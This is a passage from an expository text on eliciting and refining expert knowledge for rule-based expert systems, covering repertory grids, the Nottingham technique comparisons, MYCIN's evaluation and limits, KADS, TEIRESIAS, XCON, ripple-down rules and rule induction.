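Knowledge engineers replaced the people with diseases, rocks or faults. The things compared, called elements, should all be of the same kind and known to the expert, and should include some that people confuse. For Ray, the engineer chooses a worn bearing and the four faults in the manual's chart, including the half-closed outlet valve, which Ray never mentioned when he was thinking aloud.

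She begins with the blocked strainer, the air leak and the worn impeller. Ray says the first two make the pump rattle, while a pump with a worn impeller runs quietly. She writes "quiet" and "rattles" at the two ends of a line and chooses another three faults. When she has four contrasts, Ray rates every fault on each one, from 1 for the left end to 5 for the right.

| Contrast (1 to 5) | Blocked strainer | Air leak | Worn impeller | Half-closed valve | Worn bearing |
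|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet – rattles | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Inlet pressure normal – very low | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bearing cool – hot | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Flow steady – jumps about | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

She measures how alike two faults are by adding up the differences between their ratings on each contrast, ignoring minus signs. For the strainer and the air leak, this gives a distance of |4 − 5| + |5 − 2| + |2 − 2| + |2 − 5| = 7. The largest possible distance is 16, because two ratings can differ by at most 4 on each of the four contrasts.

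| Distance | Air leak | Worn impeller | Half-closed valve | Worn bearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked strainer | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Air leak | | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Worn impeller | | | 1 | 6 |
| Half-closed valve | | | | 7 |

Ray's ratings for the worn impeller and the half-closed valve are only 1 apart, which makes the two faults 1 − 1/16, or about 94%, alike. Yet the impeller needs replacing, while the valve only needs opening. The engineer tells Ray that the faults are nearly the same by his ratings and asks how he would tell them apart. Ray says the outlet pressure rises if the valve is half shut and drops if the impeller is worn.

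That is the distinction she was missing. She adds a fifth contrast, from low to high outlet pressure, and Ray rates the impeller 1 and the valve 5. Their distance rises to 5 out of a possible 20, so they are now 75% alike. She didn't have to ask him for a rule or know enough about pumps to think of outlet pressure herself. A near match doesn't always mean that a distinction is missing, though, because Ray might have no reason to separate two faults that had the same remedy.

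She can compare contrasts the same way, using rows instead of columns. If two rows nearly match, Ray may be describing one thing under two names, or she may have left out a fault that would separate them. She then asks Ray for such a fault and adds it as a new element. It is arbitrary which end of a contrast counts as 5, so she should also repeat the comparison with one row reversed, subtracting each of its ratings from 6.

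The arithmetic gives every contrast equal weight, although Ray may trust a pressure gauge far more than his ear. He will also rate a fault he has seen only once, and that rating will look just like the others. The grid also describes what each fault is like, while a diagnosis has to go from the signs to the fault. Ray's 5 means that a pump with an air leak rattles, but a rattling pump may instead have a blocked strainer or worn bearings. To decide between these faults, the program may need to know how common each one is, which Ray's ratings don't include.

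### Boose's interviewing programs

The procedure is regular enough for a computer to run. In the early 1980s John Boose, a researcher at Boeing, wrote the Expertise Transfer System (ETS) to automate these interviews. It prompted the expert for the elements and the contrasts between them, collected the ratings and analysed the result. An expert could produce a first prototype in about two hours without a team of knowledge engineers.

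Boose's book *Expertise transfer for expert system design* (1986) notes that people can follow the same basic procedures with paper and pencil. But 20 elements make 190 pairs to compare, and a program can compare them all after each new row and ask about a near match while the expert is still thinking about it.

ETS was for what Boose called analysis problems. Boose and Gaines (1989), in *Knowledge Acquisition for Knowledge-Based Systems*, explain that someone can typically list all the possible answers to these problems in advance, as with the faults of a pump. A grid needs this list because the answers are its elements. In a synthesis problem, such as designing a waterworks, the solver has to build an answer from parts, and there are usually too many possible answers to list.

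A single grid is also awkward when the elements are very different, since a contrast that separates two bearing faults may make no sense for a valve. Boose's later system, AQUINAS, arranged grids in hierarchies and combined them with other methods for building and testing a knowledge base. Boose and Gaines made a grid of 26 knowledge acquisition tools to find out which contrasts separated them.

They thought such tools could greatly reduce the engineer's work as a go-between, but that in most applications she would still have to set up the tool, guide the expert through it, and edit and check the results. They also complained that published case histories lacked variety, detail and evaluation. Building a prototype in two hours is impressive, but the speed doesn't show whether its rules are good.

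### The Nottingham experiments

In *An Introduction to Expert Systems and Knowledge Acquisition Techniques* (1990), a survey for the US Air Force, Heatherton and Vikan found little empirical evidence about which techniques suited which kinds of knowledge. Most of the evidence that existed came from Mike Burton, Nigel Shadbolt and colleagues at the University of Nottingham, who ran controlled comparisons in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

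Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow review the whole series of experiments in *The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods* (1999). In the central design, each participant used one natural technique (an interview or thinking aloud while solving problems) and then one contrived technique (a card sort or a laddering session), which made four combinations. The team first ran the experiment with 32 geology students and igneous rocks, in *A formal evaluation of knowledge elicitation techniques for expert systems* (1988), and then repeated it with 32 geography students and glacial features. For *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques* (Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1990), they recruited real experts, eight archaeologists who identified Stone Age flint tools and eight who identified pottery.

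To compare such different sessions, the researchers rewrote everything people said or did as if-then rules in plain English and counted the conditions. They divided the count by the total minutes spent running the session, transcribing it and turning it into rules. Suppose a session lasts 40 minutes, takes 80 minutes to write up and yields 60 conditions. Its score is 60 / (40 + 80) = 0.5 conditions a minute.

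By this measure, Burton and colleagues found that thinking aloud was the least efficient of the four techniques, despite its popularity. Card sorts and laddering did well, and tended to bring out knowledge that the interviews and think-aloud sessions missed. Thinking aloud still yielded a lot of knowledge, some of it hard to get any other way, so its low score is a reason to use it sparingly rather than drop it.

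The scoring favours sorting and laddering because their results are already nearly in the form of rules, while someone has to extract the rules from a transcript. This saves an engineer work. But the researchers didn't count the time she needs beforehand to learn the vocabulary, prepare materials or find a suitable expert. Their measure would greatly understate the effort twenty questions takes, since most of the work comes before the session.

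For the students, the team could also check how complete the elicited knowledge was by comparing it with a standard from their teachers. An individual geology student's sessions covered only about 30% of that standard, although the 32 students together covered it well. The students made very few mistakes identifying rocks while thinking aloud, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the gap. Their sessions left out much of the decision-making behind correct answers, as had happened with the surgeons who taught colonoscopy.

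The 1990 experiments had only eight experts per subject, so their results may be unreliable. The experiments suggested that the amount of knowledge people gave in later sessions depended on whether they had seen their earlier answers written out as rules, but a later study with 24 experts found no such effect.

Other experiments tested whether using a computer improved the techniques. Rugg, Corbridge and colleagues, in *A comparison of sorting techniques in knowledge acquisition* (1992), had 75 people sort fruit, a subject on which everyone is an expert. Some sorted the actual fruit, some sorted cards and some sorted labels on a screen. The types of knowledge elicited did not differ significantly between the three methods, so an engineer who prefers cards has little reason to switch to a computer.

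A knowledge engineer shouldn't rely on the expert to say which technique is working. Shadbolt recalls that in a study of lighting experts, an expert's opinion of a technique was no guide to its value. Experts are used to talking about their work, and some feel they are doing badly when they sort cards. But contrived techniques such as card sorting produced as much knowledge in the study as natural ones, and sometimes more.

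### Propositions per minute

Robert Hoffman, an American psychologist, had proposed a similar measure of efficiency in 1987. He counted informative propositions per minute of total task time. A proposition is a single statement, such as "a half-closed valve raises the outlet pressure", and it is informative if the engineer doesn't already have it. Total task time includes preparing, running and analysing the session.

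Suppose a two-hour interview takes another four hours to prepare and analyse, and yields 180 new propositions in 360 minutes of work, or 0.5 a minute. A one-hour card sort that takes another half hour of work and yields 90 propositions in those 90 minutes produces 1 a minute. The sort looks twice as efficient, although it produced half as many propositions. If the expert's time is the scarce resource, the two are equally efficient, at 1.5 propositions per minute of that time.

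Hoffman's measure doesn't count repetition, which makes it better than a plain count of conditions. However, a technique scores higher if the engineer uses it early, when almost everything is new to her. A fair comparison requires varying the order of techniques or starting each one with a different expert.

The 1995 review by Hoffman and colleagues, including Shadbolt, Burton and Klein, combined the experimental comparisons with practical recommendations. Shadbolt cites it for the idea that different techniques bring out different kinds of knowledge, though he says only that this has been alleged. The idea fits the Nottingham finding that sorting and laddering filled gaps left by interviews. Neale's 1988 review had already concluded that no method has an advantage in every case, and that engineers should choose according to the subject, the task, the expert and their own skills.

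### Why a high yield can mislead

The geologist's card sort shows how little a count of rules or conditions may mean. Written out in full, his 18 rocks and seven sorts make 18 rules with 126 conditions. The andesite rule has seven conditions, although two would be enough to identify the rock. The rules for dunite, lherzolite and peridotite add another 21, but all three rules have the same conditions, so a program could not use them to tell those rocks apart. Shadbolt and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, calling the number of items in a knowledge base "a crude measure at best".

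People can also produce rules without any expertise. In the last study of their 1990 paper, Burton and colleagues used the same kind of elicitation with people who knew nothing about a subject. These people built plausible knowledge bases from common sense alone. An engineer who is new to the subject may not be able to tell such a knowledge base from an expert's. Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders would therefore be useful here too. If outsiders score nearly as well as experts on a technique, much of what it yields is probably not expertise.

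An expert may not use a rule even if it is true and specialised. Shadbolt quotes a geologist who identified a specimen while thinking aloud. He noticed coarse grain and big crystals, then said almost immediately that it was Shap granite, which he knew "just because everybody's seen" it. He went through the quartz, the cleavage and the flakes of black mica afterwards. A rule built from all those features would describe the rock correctly, but he had recognised a famous teaching specimen before he mentioned most of them. The difference matters if the engineer wants to train other geologists to work as this one does, but much less if she only wants the right name for the rock.

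For that second purpose she needs to know whether the finished program identifies rocks correctly, which the yield doesn't measure. To find out, researchers could build a separate knowledge base from each technique and test them all on held-out cases, as PUFF's builders did with their single set of rules. This would take far more work than counting conditions, since each knowledge base would need enough rules to run.

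The tasks in these experiments were also mostly identification, classification and diagnosis. Sorting and laddering suit these tasks because their answers form a list of named things. The results are weaker evidence about jobs such as planning a week's repairs, where the expert must fit many decisions together.

An engineer can choose techniques that tend to fail in different ways, but she should also consider what kind of expert she is working with. Shadbolt distinguishes academics, who organise their subject logically and like to explain it, from practitioners, who think in terms of the cases they handle. He adds a third type, the "samurai", whose skill is pure performance and who will turn almost any session into a demonstration. An academic will probably take easily to laddering, while a practitioner may say more when given a case with some of the facts held back.

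| Technique | Knowledge it brings out | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Vocabulary, general rules, exceptions | Easy to start, slow to transcribe and analyse | The expert gives the manual's rule or leaves out steps |
| Thinking aloud | The order of steps and intermediate results in one case | Least efficient in the Nottingham experiments | The expert recognises the answer and has nothing to report |
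| Card sort | The features an expert uses to group things | Short session, little to transcribe | Long rules with redundant conditions |
| Laddering | Kinds, sub-kinds and what separates them | Quick to write up, but needs close guidance | A tidy hierarchy hides careless answers |
| Twenty questions | What the expert wants to know, and in what order | The engineer must prepare cases and know the subject | Covers only the cases she prepared |
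| Limited time | What the expert attends to first | Short session with realistic material | The expert invents a shortcut he never normally uses |
| Repertory grid | Contrasts between similar things, including ones he had not mentioned | Every new element or contrast needs more ratings | Leaves out how common each answer is and what to do about it |

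## Building the rules and correcting them against cases

To turn a transcript, a card sort or a repertory grid into a working system, the engineer has to decide what each rule concludes, which conditions it needs and in what order the program tries them. The expert has usually said little about any of this. The builders of MYCIN, the Stanford program whose inference engine PUFF borrowed, wrote an unusually full account of how they made these decisions and what they later regretted.

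Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and their colleagues designed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on which antibiotics to give a patient with a serious infection, often before the laboratory had identified the organism. It first covered blood infections and later meningitis. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, a history of the program's tests, the team had run perhaps a hundred cases by 1973 and revised the knowledge base whenever one exposed a problem.

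### A MYCIN rule and the test by outside specialists

Rule 535, one of the meningitis rules, has five conditions: the infection is meningitis, the only evidence is circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. Circumstantial evidence means facts about the patient rather than organisms found in a laboratory sample. If all five conditions hold, the cause may be the pneumococcus, with certainty 0.3, or *E. coli*, with certainty 0.2. The numbers are low because alcoholism is only weak evidence, but MYCIN had about 40 such rules for bacterial meningitis and combined their results before recommending a drug.

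An antibiotic recommendation is hard to mark right or wrong because good doctors prescribe differently. In two early studies, specialists who knew they were judging a computer approved of about 75% of MYCIN's advice. The team could not tell whether 75% was good, because nobody had measured how often specialists would approve of each other's advice. The judges also seemed to apply different and perhaps stricter standards to a program than to a colleague.

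Yu, Fagan and colleagues dealt with both problems in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received and put the ten prescriptions for each case in random order. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged them without knowing who had written each one or that a program had written any.

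| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Average of the five Stanford specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
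| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but it beat the best Stanford specialist by only two ratings out of 80, and ten cases are too few to show that it was better. The result does support the weaker claim that MYCIN's advice on hard cases of one disease was about as acceptable as a specialist's. A score much closer to 100% was hardly possible, because the judges disagreed among themselves. For one patient, MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin alone, while the other four judges wanted a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

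MYCIN also recommended drugs sparingly. The hospital's own doctors never missed a treatable organism either, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

### What the rules did not contain

William Clancey, who had joined the MYCIN team in 1975, wrote a tutoring program called GUIDON to teach medical students the rules that let MYCIN prescribe like a specialist. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1982) admits that the team thought of this as a simple application of MYCIN and was completely surprised by how little the program could explain to a student.

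MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but the rule did not contain this reason. If a user typed "WHY", MYCIN could only show the rule it was trying to apply and the question the rule would help to settle. A doctor who knows the reason can break the rule when a child's infection is more dangerous than black teeth, but MYCIN had no basis for making that exception.

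When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, so they had not been withholding the reasons. Others gave a reason, but so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reporting steps they consciously went through. An engineer who wants justifications in the knowledge base may therefore need a textbook or a physiologist as well as the expert.

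The rules didn't state MYCIN's strategy either. Part of it lay in the order of each rule's conditions, which matters in MYCIN, though not in logic, because the program works backwards and settles the conditions from first to last. When it tries rule 535, it finds out whether the infection is meningitis, then whether the meningitis is bacterial, and only then asks about alcohol. The other rules of this kind opened the same way, so MYCIN always narrowed its diagnosis from infection to meningitis to bacterial meningitis to a particular organism. A teacher would explain this plan to a student, but GUIDON had no way to find and explain it because the authors had built it into the order of the conditions.

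The age condition in rule 535 comes just before the alcohol condition so that MYCIN won't ask whether a small child drinks. A student who took all five conditions as medical evidence might wrongly conclude that being over 17 is a risk factor for this kind of meningitis.

Some of MYCIN's questions came in an order that nobody had planned, because the program tried the relevant rules in numerical order. In one consultation, it asked about neurosurgery, then crowded housing, alcohol, infections caught in hospital, ear infections and burns. Physicians usually pick a suspected disease and ask about whatever would confirm it, so a student who copied MYCIN's questioning would learn a bad habit, even though the program prescribes well.

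Clancey then separated these kinds of knowledge in a successor called NEOMYCIN. He spent many hours with the original authors finding out what each condition was for. One rule turned the level of protein in the spinal fluid into 18 certainty figures spread over five ranges. An expert summarized it by saying that a level below 40 suggests a virus, and a level above 100 suggests bacteria, a fungus or tuberculosis. NEOMYCIN had an explicit hierarchy of diseases and general rules for its strategy, such as considering common causes before unusual ones.

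A decade later, Clancey (1993) still defended the separation in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, but pointed out a drawback. If the engineer specifies exactly when a strategy applies, the program needs more facts before it can use the strategy, and may fail to use it where it would have helped.

### Describing the method before writing the rules

By the late 1980s, several research groups had concluded that engineers were writing rules too early. They wanted engineers to describe first how the expert solves problems, without thinking about any programming language, and to fill in the facts afterwards. The best-known method of this kind was KADS, which researchers at the University of Amsterdam and their partners developed with European Community funding. In 1991, Nwana and colleagues thought it was becoming the de facto standard in Europe.

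KADS divides a description of expertise into four layers. For Ray's pumps, they might contain the following:

- The domain layer holds facts, such as that a blocked strainer lowers the inlet pressure and that an air leak makes the flow jump about.
- The inference layer holds the kinds of step Ray can take, such as suggesting faults that would explain a sign, or finding a reading that would differ between two suspected faults.
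- The task layer puts the steps in order. Ray reads the signs, suggests faults and looks for further readings until only one fault is left.
- The strategy layer holds decisions about the tasks themselves, such as stopping an overheating pump before diagnosing it.

An engineer who later wanted to diagnose car engines could replace the facts and keep most of the rest. KADS offered a library of reusable patterns called interpretation models, which she could also use to make sense of a transcript. When Ray says "So nothing's jammed", she could recognise the general step of ruling out a possible cause, whereas earlier engineers would have turned the sentence straight into a rule. She would also split up rule 535, putting the link between alcoholism and the pneumococcus with the facts and the narrowing from meningitis to bacterial meningitis with the task.

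Nwana and colleagues found no clear guidelines in KADS for choosing an interpretation model. An engineer who starts from the wrong model will misread much of what the expert says. Nwana and colleagues also noted that researchers still disagreed about whether facts can be separated from how people use them.

Other researchers built the method into software. *Knowledge-acquisition tools with explicit problem-solving models* (Birmingham and Klinker, 1993) reviews six such programs. Each is designed for one way of solving problems, so it asks the expert only for the kinds of knowledge needed to solve problems that way.

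MOLE builds diagnostic systems. These systems ask which symptoms, or complaints, are present, propose explanations for each, and then ask for information that would separate the explanations. MOLE therefore asks the expert for complaints, explanations and ways to tell the explanations apart. For a coal-burning power plant, an expert might enter "loss-in-gas" as a complaint and "low-heat-transfer" as an explanation. Once the system can run, the expert gives MOLE a test case with the correct diagnosis. If MOLE reaches a different diagnosis, it looks for a missing explanation or a missing way to separate two of them, and suggests a remedy.

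SALT builds systems for design tasks. These systems propose a value for one part at a time, check it against the constraints, and revise earlier choices when a constraint fails. SALT asks the expert for procedures, constraints and fixes. In an example from elevator design, the expert's procedure for finding the space beside a centre-opening door was to halve the difference between the platform width and the opening width. For a 70-inch platform and a 42-inch opening, the space is (70 − 42) / 2 = 14 inches. SALT turned the procedure into a working rule without any programming by the expert.

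The form also had a line for the reason, where the expert wrote that such doors look best centred on the platform. MYCIN included no comparable reason for its tetracycline rule.

SALT can also check for gaps because its method is fixed. If the expert enters a constraint without a fix, SALT prompts for one. If two formulas depend on each other's results, it detects the circular dependency and prompts for a starting value.

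An elevator expert used SALT to produce the first version of a system called VT, and experts were still maintaining and extending VT themselves when Birmingham and Klinker wrote. This is better evidence for SALT than a quick prototype would be, because VT had to keep working through real changes. But when researchers used SALT for scheduling, they had to change both its method and the kinds of knowledge it collected. Birmingham and Klinker call such tools brittle because they fail on any problem that doesn't fit their method. The tools are also at least as complex as the systems they build.

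Someone must first recognise that the tool suits the job. People know their work by its details, which a general description of a method leaves out. Someone writing a project proposal is unlikely to think of it as a "reporting task". Birmingham and Klinker knew of no classification that matched real jobs to methods.

### Extracting knowledge or building a model

The modelling school also objected to the way people talked about knowledge acquisition. Feigenbaum had written that engineers "extracted and polished" PUFF's rules. Vlaanderen (1990), in *Automated Knowledge Acquisition for Expert Systems*, took the bottleneck literally and pictured human knowledge as a tangled mass that the engineer has to get out of a narrow-necked bottle and put into the right compartments of the expert system. Nwana and colleagues wanted to drop the metaphor because it implies that the expert's head already contains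 finished concepts that only need to be extracted.

Clancey once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". By 1993, he thought a more accurate title would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

Both sides interview experts and write down what they learn, but their disagreement affects what an engineer expects to happen next. If she is extracting knowledge, she can stop when the expert has nothing left to say, and any error in the program is a copying mistake. If she is building a model, she has to choose what to leave out, and another engineer could build a different model that works just as well. She should also expect new errors whenever people use the model in circumstances she did not foresee.

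MYCIN's history mostly supports the second view. Specialists supplied the medical content, since an engineer would not have come up with the link between alcoholism and the pneumococcus. But the doctors had no ready-made structure for representing several samples taken from the same part of a patient's body at different times, and the team put a great deal of effort into developing one from 1975 to 1977.

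Clancey also describes a San Francisco Bay Area outbreak of a fungal meningitis that people normally caught by visiting the San Joaquin Valley. Freak winds had carried the organism to the Bay Area. A doctor who understands how the disease spreads can make sense of this, but a rule that depends on the patient's travels would fail in these cases.

Some researchers went further and argued that the descriptions people give before working on a problem matter less than what they develop through direct experience with it. This position, called situated cognition, is also a problem for KADS, because its library consists of descriptions from earlier problems. *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* calls for an experiment to test how well the available tools meet this challenge.

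### Tracing a wrong diagnosis to a rule

The first version of a knowledge base will contain errors, and the developers of business systems found that a wrong answer is a good way to prompt an expert. Davis (1977), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, described the program TEIRESIAS, which organised the whole conversation around such errors. A longer version, *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (1979), explains that TEIRESIAS must first show the expert where the results came from, because he can't say what is missing from the knowledge base until he knows what is already in it.

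*Knowledge Acquisition I* (1980), a draft book chapter, describes how TEIRESIAS guides an expert back through MYCIN's reasoning after he notices that it has identified the wrong organisms. If MYCIN has drawn a conclusion it should not have, he looks at the rule responsible. If that rule's conditions are sound but MYCIN wrongly judged one of them true, he moves back to the rule that led to that judgment. If MYCIN has missed an organism, he looks for the condition that stopped the relevant rule from applying. Eventually he finds a rule to change or a place where a new one is needed.

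The fault can be several steps away from the wrong answer. In a consultation that Clancey reproduces, a user asked whether MYCIN had considered that the patient might be taking steroids, which make certain bacteria more likely. MYCIN replied that the patient was already known not to have received any, although it had never asked about steroids. It had asked only whether the patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences, and the user had said no. MYCIN used one rule to conclude from this answer that the patient's immune system was not suppressed, and another to conclude from that result that the patient had not taken steroids. If the patient had been taking them, an expert who rewrote the steroid rule would have made the correction in the wrong place.

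TEIRESIAS also compared each new rule with patterns it had found in the existing ones. If similar rules usually had a condition that the new one lacked, it could point out the omission. This comparison catches some oversights, but it also encourages the expert to make new rules like the old ones, mistakes included.

The rule format of TEIRESIAS deterred physicians from using it. A more basic difficulty was that an expert who changed a rule to correct one diagnosis could unknowingly make another wrong, because the changed rule applies to every later case and other rules may depend on its conclusions.

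### The upkeep of XCON

In a large system, this kind of repair can become a permanent job, as it did at Digital with its order-checking program XCON, first called R1. In 1987, Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported that XCON had reached 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or about 12 every working day. They considered its performance satisfactory, but it was becoming harder to change.

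Much of this work was needed because Digital kept bringing out new computers and parts, not because elicitation had been poor. Even a perfect set of rules would soon have been out of date. An engineer who budgets only for the first interviews will underestimate the cost of any system whose subject changes this quickly.

But part of the difficulty was that XCON's rules, like those Clancey had studied in MYCIN, contained unstated decisions about what to do first, and anyone who changed a rule had to work these out. Digital's engineers began to rewrite the program using a method called RIME ("R1's Implicit Made Explicit"). Digital could afford a team for this because XCON handled its orders. A hospital laboratory with one busy expert needs a way to make corrections that takes fewer people and less time.

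### GARVAN-ES1 and ripple-down rules

GARVAN-ES1 was a system of about that size. It wrote comments on thyroid hormone tests for the Garvan Institute in Sydney, and went into routine use in the mid-1980s. Paul Compton and his colleagues there reported that experts accepted 96% of its comments at the start and 99.7% four years later, while the knowledge base roughly doubled in size. The builders therefore had to add about as much knowledge to raise the number of acceptable comments from 960 to 997 in every 1,000 as they had needed to reach 960.

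An expert could usually say quickly what was wrong with a comment, but finding a rule change that fixed it without spoiling correct ones took much longer. In 1990, Compton and Bob Jansen proposed a structure called ripple-down rules, in which the program decides where the correction goes.

The program stores each rule with the case that prompted it. When it gets a new case wrong, it finds the rule responsible and shows the expert the new case beside the stored one. The expert gives the right conclusion and picks a feature that distinguishes the two cases. The program combines these into an exception to the faulty rule, so it tries the exception only on cases that satisfy that rule.

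Suppose Ray trains such a program to decide when to shut down a pump. The program starts with one default, which is to leave the pump running. These are the first three cases where Ray disagrees with it, with temperatures in degrees Celsius.

| Case | Bearing now | Bearing that morning | Air | Ray's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 70 | 15 | Shut down |
| 2 | 84 | 84 | 33 | Leave running |
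| 3 | 86 | 68 | 34 | Shut down |

In case 1, the program follows its default and leaves the pump running. Ray corrects it, giving the manual's reason that the bearing is above 80, and this becomes rule 1.

In case 2, rule 1 calls for shutting the pump down, but Ray disagrees. The program shows him case 1 and lists the differences, which are the bearing's morning temperature and the air temperature. Ray says it was hot out, so the program adds rule 2 as an exception for days when the air is above 30.

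Case 3 satisfies both rules, so the program leaves the pump running. Ray disagrees again. This time the program shows him case 2, where the weather was almost the same, so he can't use the weather to tell the two cases apart. He notices that the bearing has risen 18 degrees since the morning. The program adds an exception to the exception, and the knowledge base now looks like this:

- Leave the pump running.
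  - Rule 1 (from case 1): if the bearing is above 80, shut the pump down.
    - Rule 2 (from case 2): but if the air is above 30, leave it running.
      - Rule 3 (from case 3): but if the bearing has risen more than 10 degrees since the morning, shut it down.

The rules now give the right answer for all three cases. Case 1 stops at rule 1 because the day was cool, and case 2 stops at rule 2 because the bearing's temperature had not risen. Ray never had to state his real rule, which depends on how fast the bearing heats up. He gave a poor reason for case 2, but a later case exposed it and he had to make only a small repair.

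The poor reason still makes extra work for Ray. If a bearing stays at 84 all week in cool weather, the program will shut the pump down, and Ray will have to explain about the rate of heating again, as a second exception to rule 1. If a bearing climbs from 50 to 78 in a morning, no rule will apply, and he will have to add another rule under the default. With ripple-down rules, experts don't have to reorganise the knowledge base, but they may have to enter the same knowledge in several places.

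The protection for old cases is also limited. Ray chooses a feature that the stored case lacks, so the new exception can't change the answer for that case. But it can change correct answers for other cases that reached the same rule, and nobody will notice unless the program keeps and checks those cases too. The same thing can happen when people use test results to correct a language model's skill file.

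Researchers rebuilt GARVAN-ES1's knowledge as ripple-down rules. The method suits a laboratory because a specialist can catch errors in the reports before they go out. It would be much riskier in a system that acts without review, since some corrections come only after the program gets a real case wrong.

A ripple-down knowledge base would also make a poor textbook because, like MYCIN's rules, it depends heavily on order, and the order reflects which cases happened to arrive first. But unlike with MYCIN, people can change it without understanding the whole order, and each rule comes with a case that shows why it was added.

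### Reasons that fit the occasion

Compton and Jansen based this method on the view that when experts explain a conclusion, they justify it in a way that fits the particular situation and never report how they reached it.

Suppose Ray has decided that a pump has a blocked strainer. If an apprentice suspects an air leak, Ray will point out that the inlet pressure is very low. If the apprentice thinks the pump has jammed, Ray will mention the low motor current. Both reasons are true and would convince the apprentice, but Ray chose each one to rule out the apprentice's suggestion, and he may have recognised the fault by its sound. If an engineer turned either reason into a general rule, it would only distinguish a blocked strainer from the one fault Ray was ruling out.

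This would explain why a stated rule so often needs exceptions. The expert left out whatever was not in doubt at the time, and a later case may call it into question. It also fits Clancey's experience with the physicians who could follow a rule but not say why it was correct.

Compton and Jansen's "never" is too strong, though. When Ray thought aloud, he read the inlet pressure and then named the strainer, and Ericsson and Simon give good reasons to believe that such remarks report intermediate results he really had in mind. The claim is more convincing for the answers experts give when asked "why?" after the decision. GARVAN-ES1's growth does not settle whether experts report their reasoning accurately, because even an accurate report of the reasoning about one patient would have left out exceptions that this patient did not raise.

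A researcher could test the claim more directly by having experts defend the same diagnosis against different wrong alternatives. If Compton and Jansen are right, the experts' reasons should change with the alternative, but if the experts are reporting how they reached the diagnosis, their reasons should stay much the same.

Ripple-down rules can work even if the claim is false, since the expert only has to name a real difference between two cases. The expert also judges only cases that have occurred. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* warns that experts' answers become rather speculative when combinations of data fall outside their experience. Thirty yes-or-no findings allow more than a billion combinations, most of which may never occur in a patient, so an engineer who tries to complete the rules by asking about every gap will collect many guesses.

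## Inferring rules from an expert's decisions

A knowledge engineer who can't get usable rules by asking an expert for them can record the expert's decisions in a large number of cases and have a program find rules that reproduce those decisions. This method, called rule induction, doesn't require the expert to explain any decision. Sometimes the right answers are available from another source, and the program can learn from those instead.

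### Chemistry rules from recorded spectra

Meta-DENDRAL, which Feigenbaum's group wrote to get around the bottleneck, learned rules from the mass spectra of molecules whose structures chemists already knew. Each rule links an arrangement of atoms to the bonds that will break when a molecule containing it goes through a mass spectrometer.

The program first matched the readings in every spectrum to breaks that could have caused them, and added up the evidence for each kind of break across all the molecules. Then it searched for rules, starting with the most general one, roughly that anything can break off from anything. It made this rule more specific one step at a time and dropped any version without supporting evidence. It also stopped when a version covered too few molecules, since such a rule is little more than a list of its examples. Finally, it checked the surviving rules against contradicting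 evidence, merged rules that rested on the same evidence, narrowed some to remove contradictions, and broadened others where this did no harm.

Feigenbaum reports that the resulting rules were about as good as those of the group's own chemists, and that in some tests the program recreated rules the chemists had supplied earlier. The group then tried the program on a family of complex ringed molecules whose behaviour chemists had not fully worked out. For each subfamily, it found a set of rules that interviews could not have produced, because nobody knew them yet. Experts judged the rules excellent, and a major chemistry journal published a paper on them in 1976.

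The chemists still contributed a good deal. Meta-DENDRAL wrote its rules in the format DENDRAL already used, and its users could impose constraints to steer the rules. Feigenbaum's evidence for the new rules is also the experts' opinion of them, rather than a count of the new spectra the rules predicted correctly.

### Two sets of rules for soybean diseases

Michalski and Chilausky (1980), in *Knowledge acquisition by encoding expert rules versus computer induction from examples*, made the best-known direct comparison between asking experts for their rules and inducing rules from their decisions. They built two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. They wrote one set from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they make a diagnosis, and a program induced the other from 290 diseased plants that pathologists had already diagnosed. They then tested both sets on 340 held-out cases covering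 15 diseases.

The advisory system that came out of this work used both sets. Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, give these results for the 340 cases:

| | Expert-stated rules | Induced rules |
|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease somewhere among the diagnoses offered | 96.9% | 100% |
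| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diagnoses offered | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The experts look much better in the second row than in the first. Their rules nearly always put the right disease on a list of about three, but often ranked it below a wrong one. The pathologists evidently knew which signs went with which disease, but their rules did much worse at weighing the signs against each other, and the researchers had decided part of that weighing for them.

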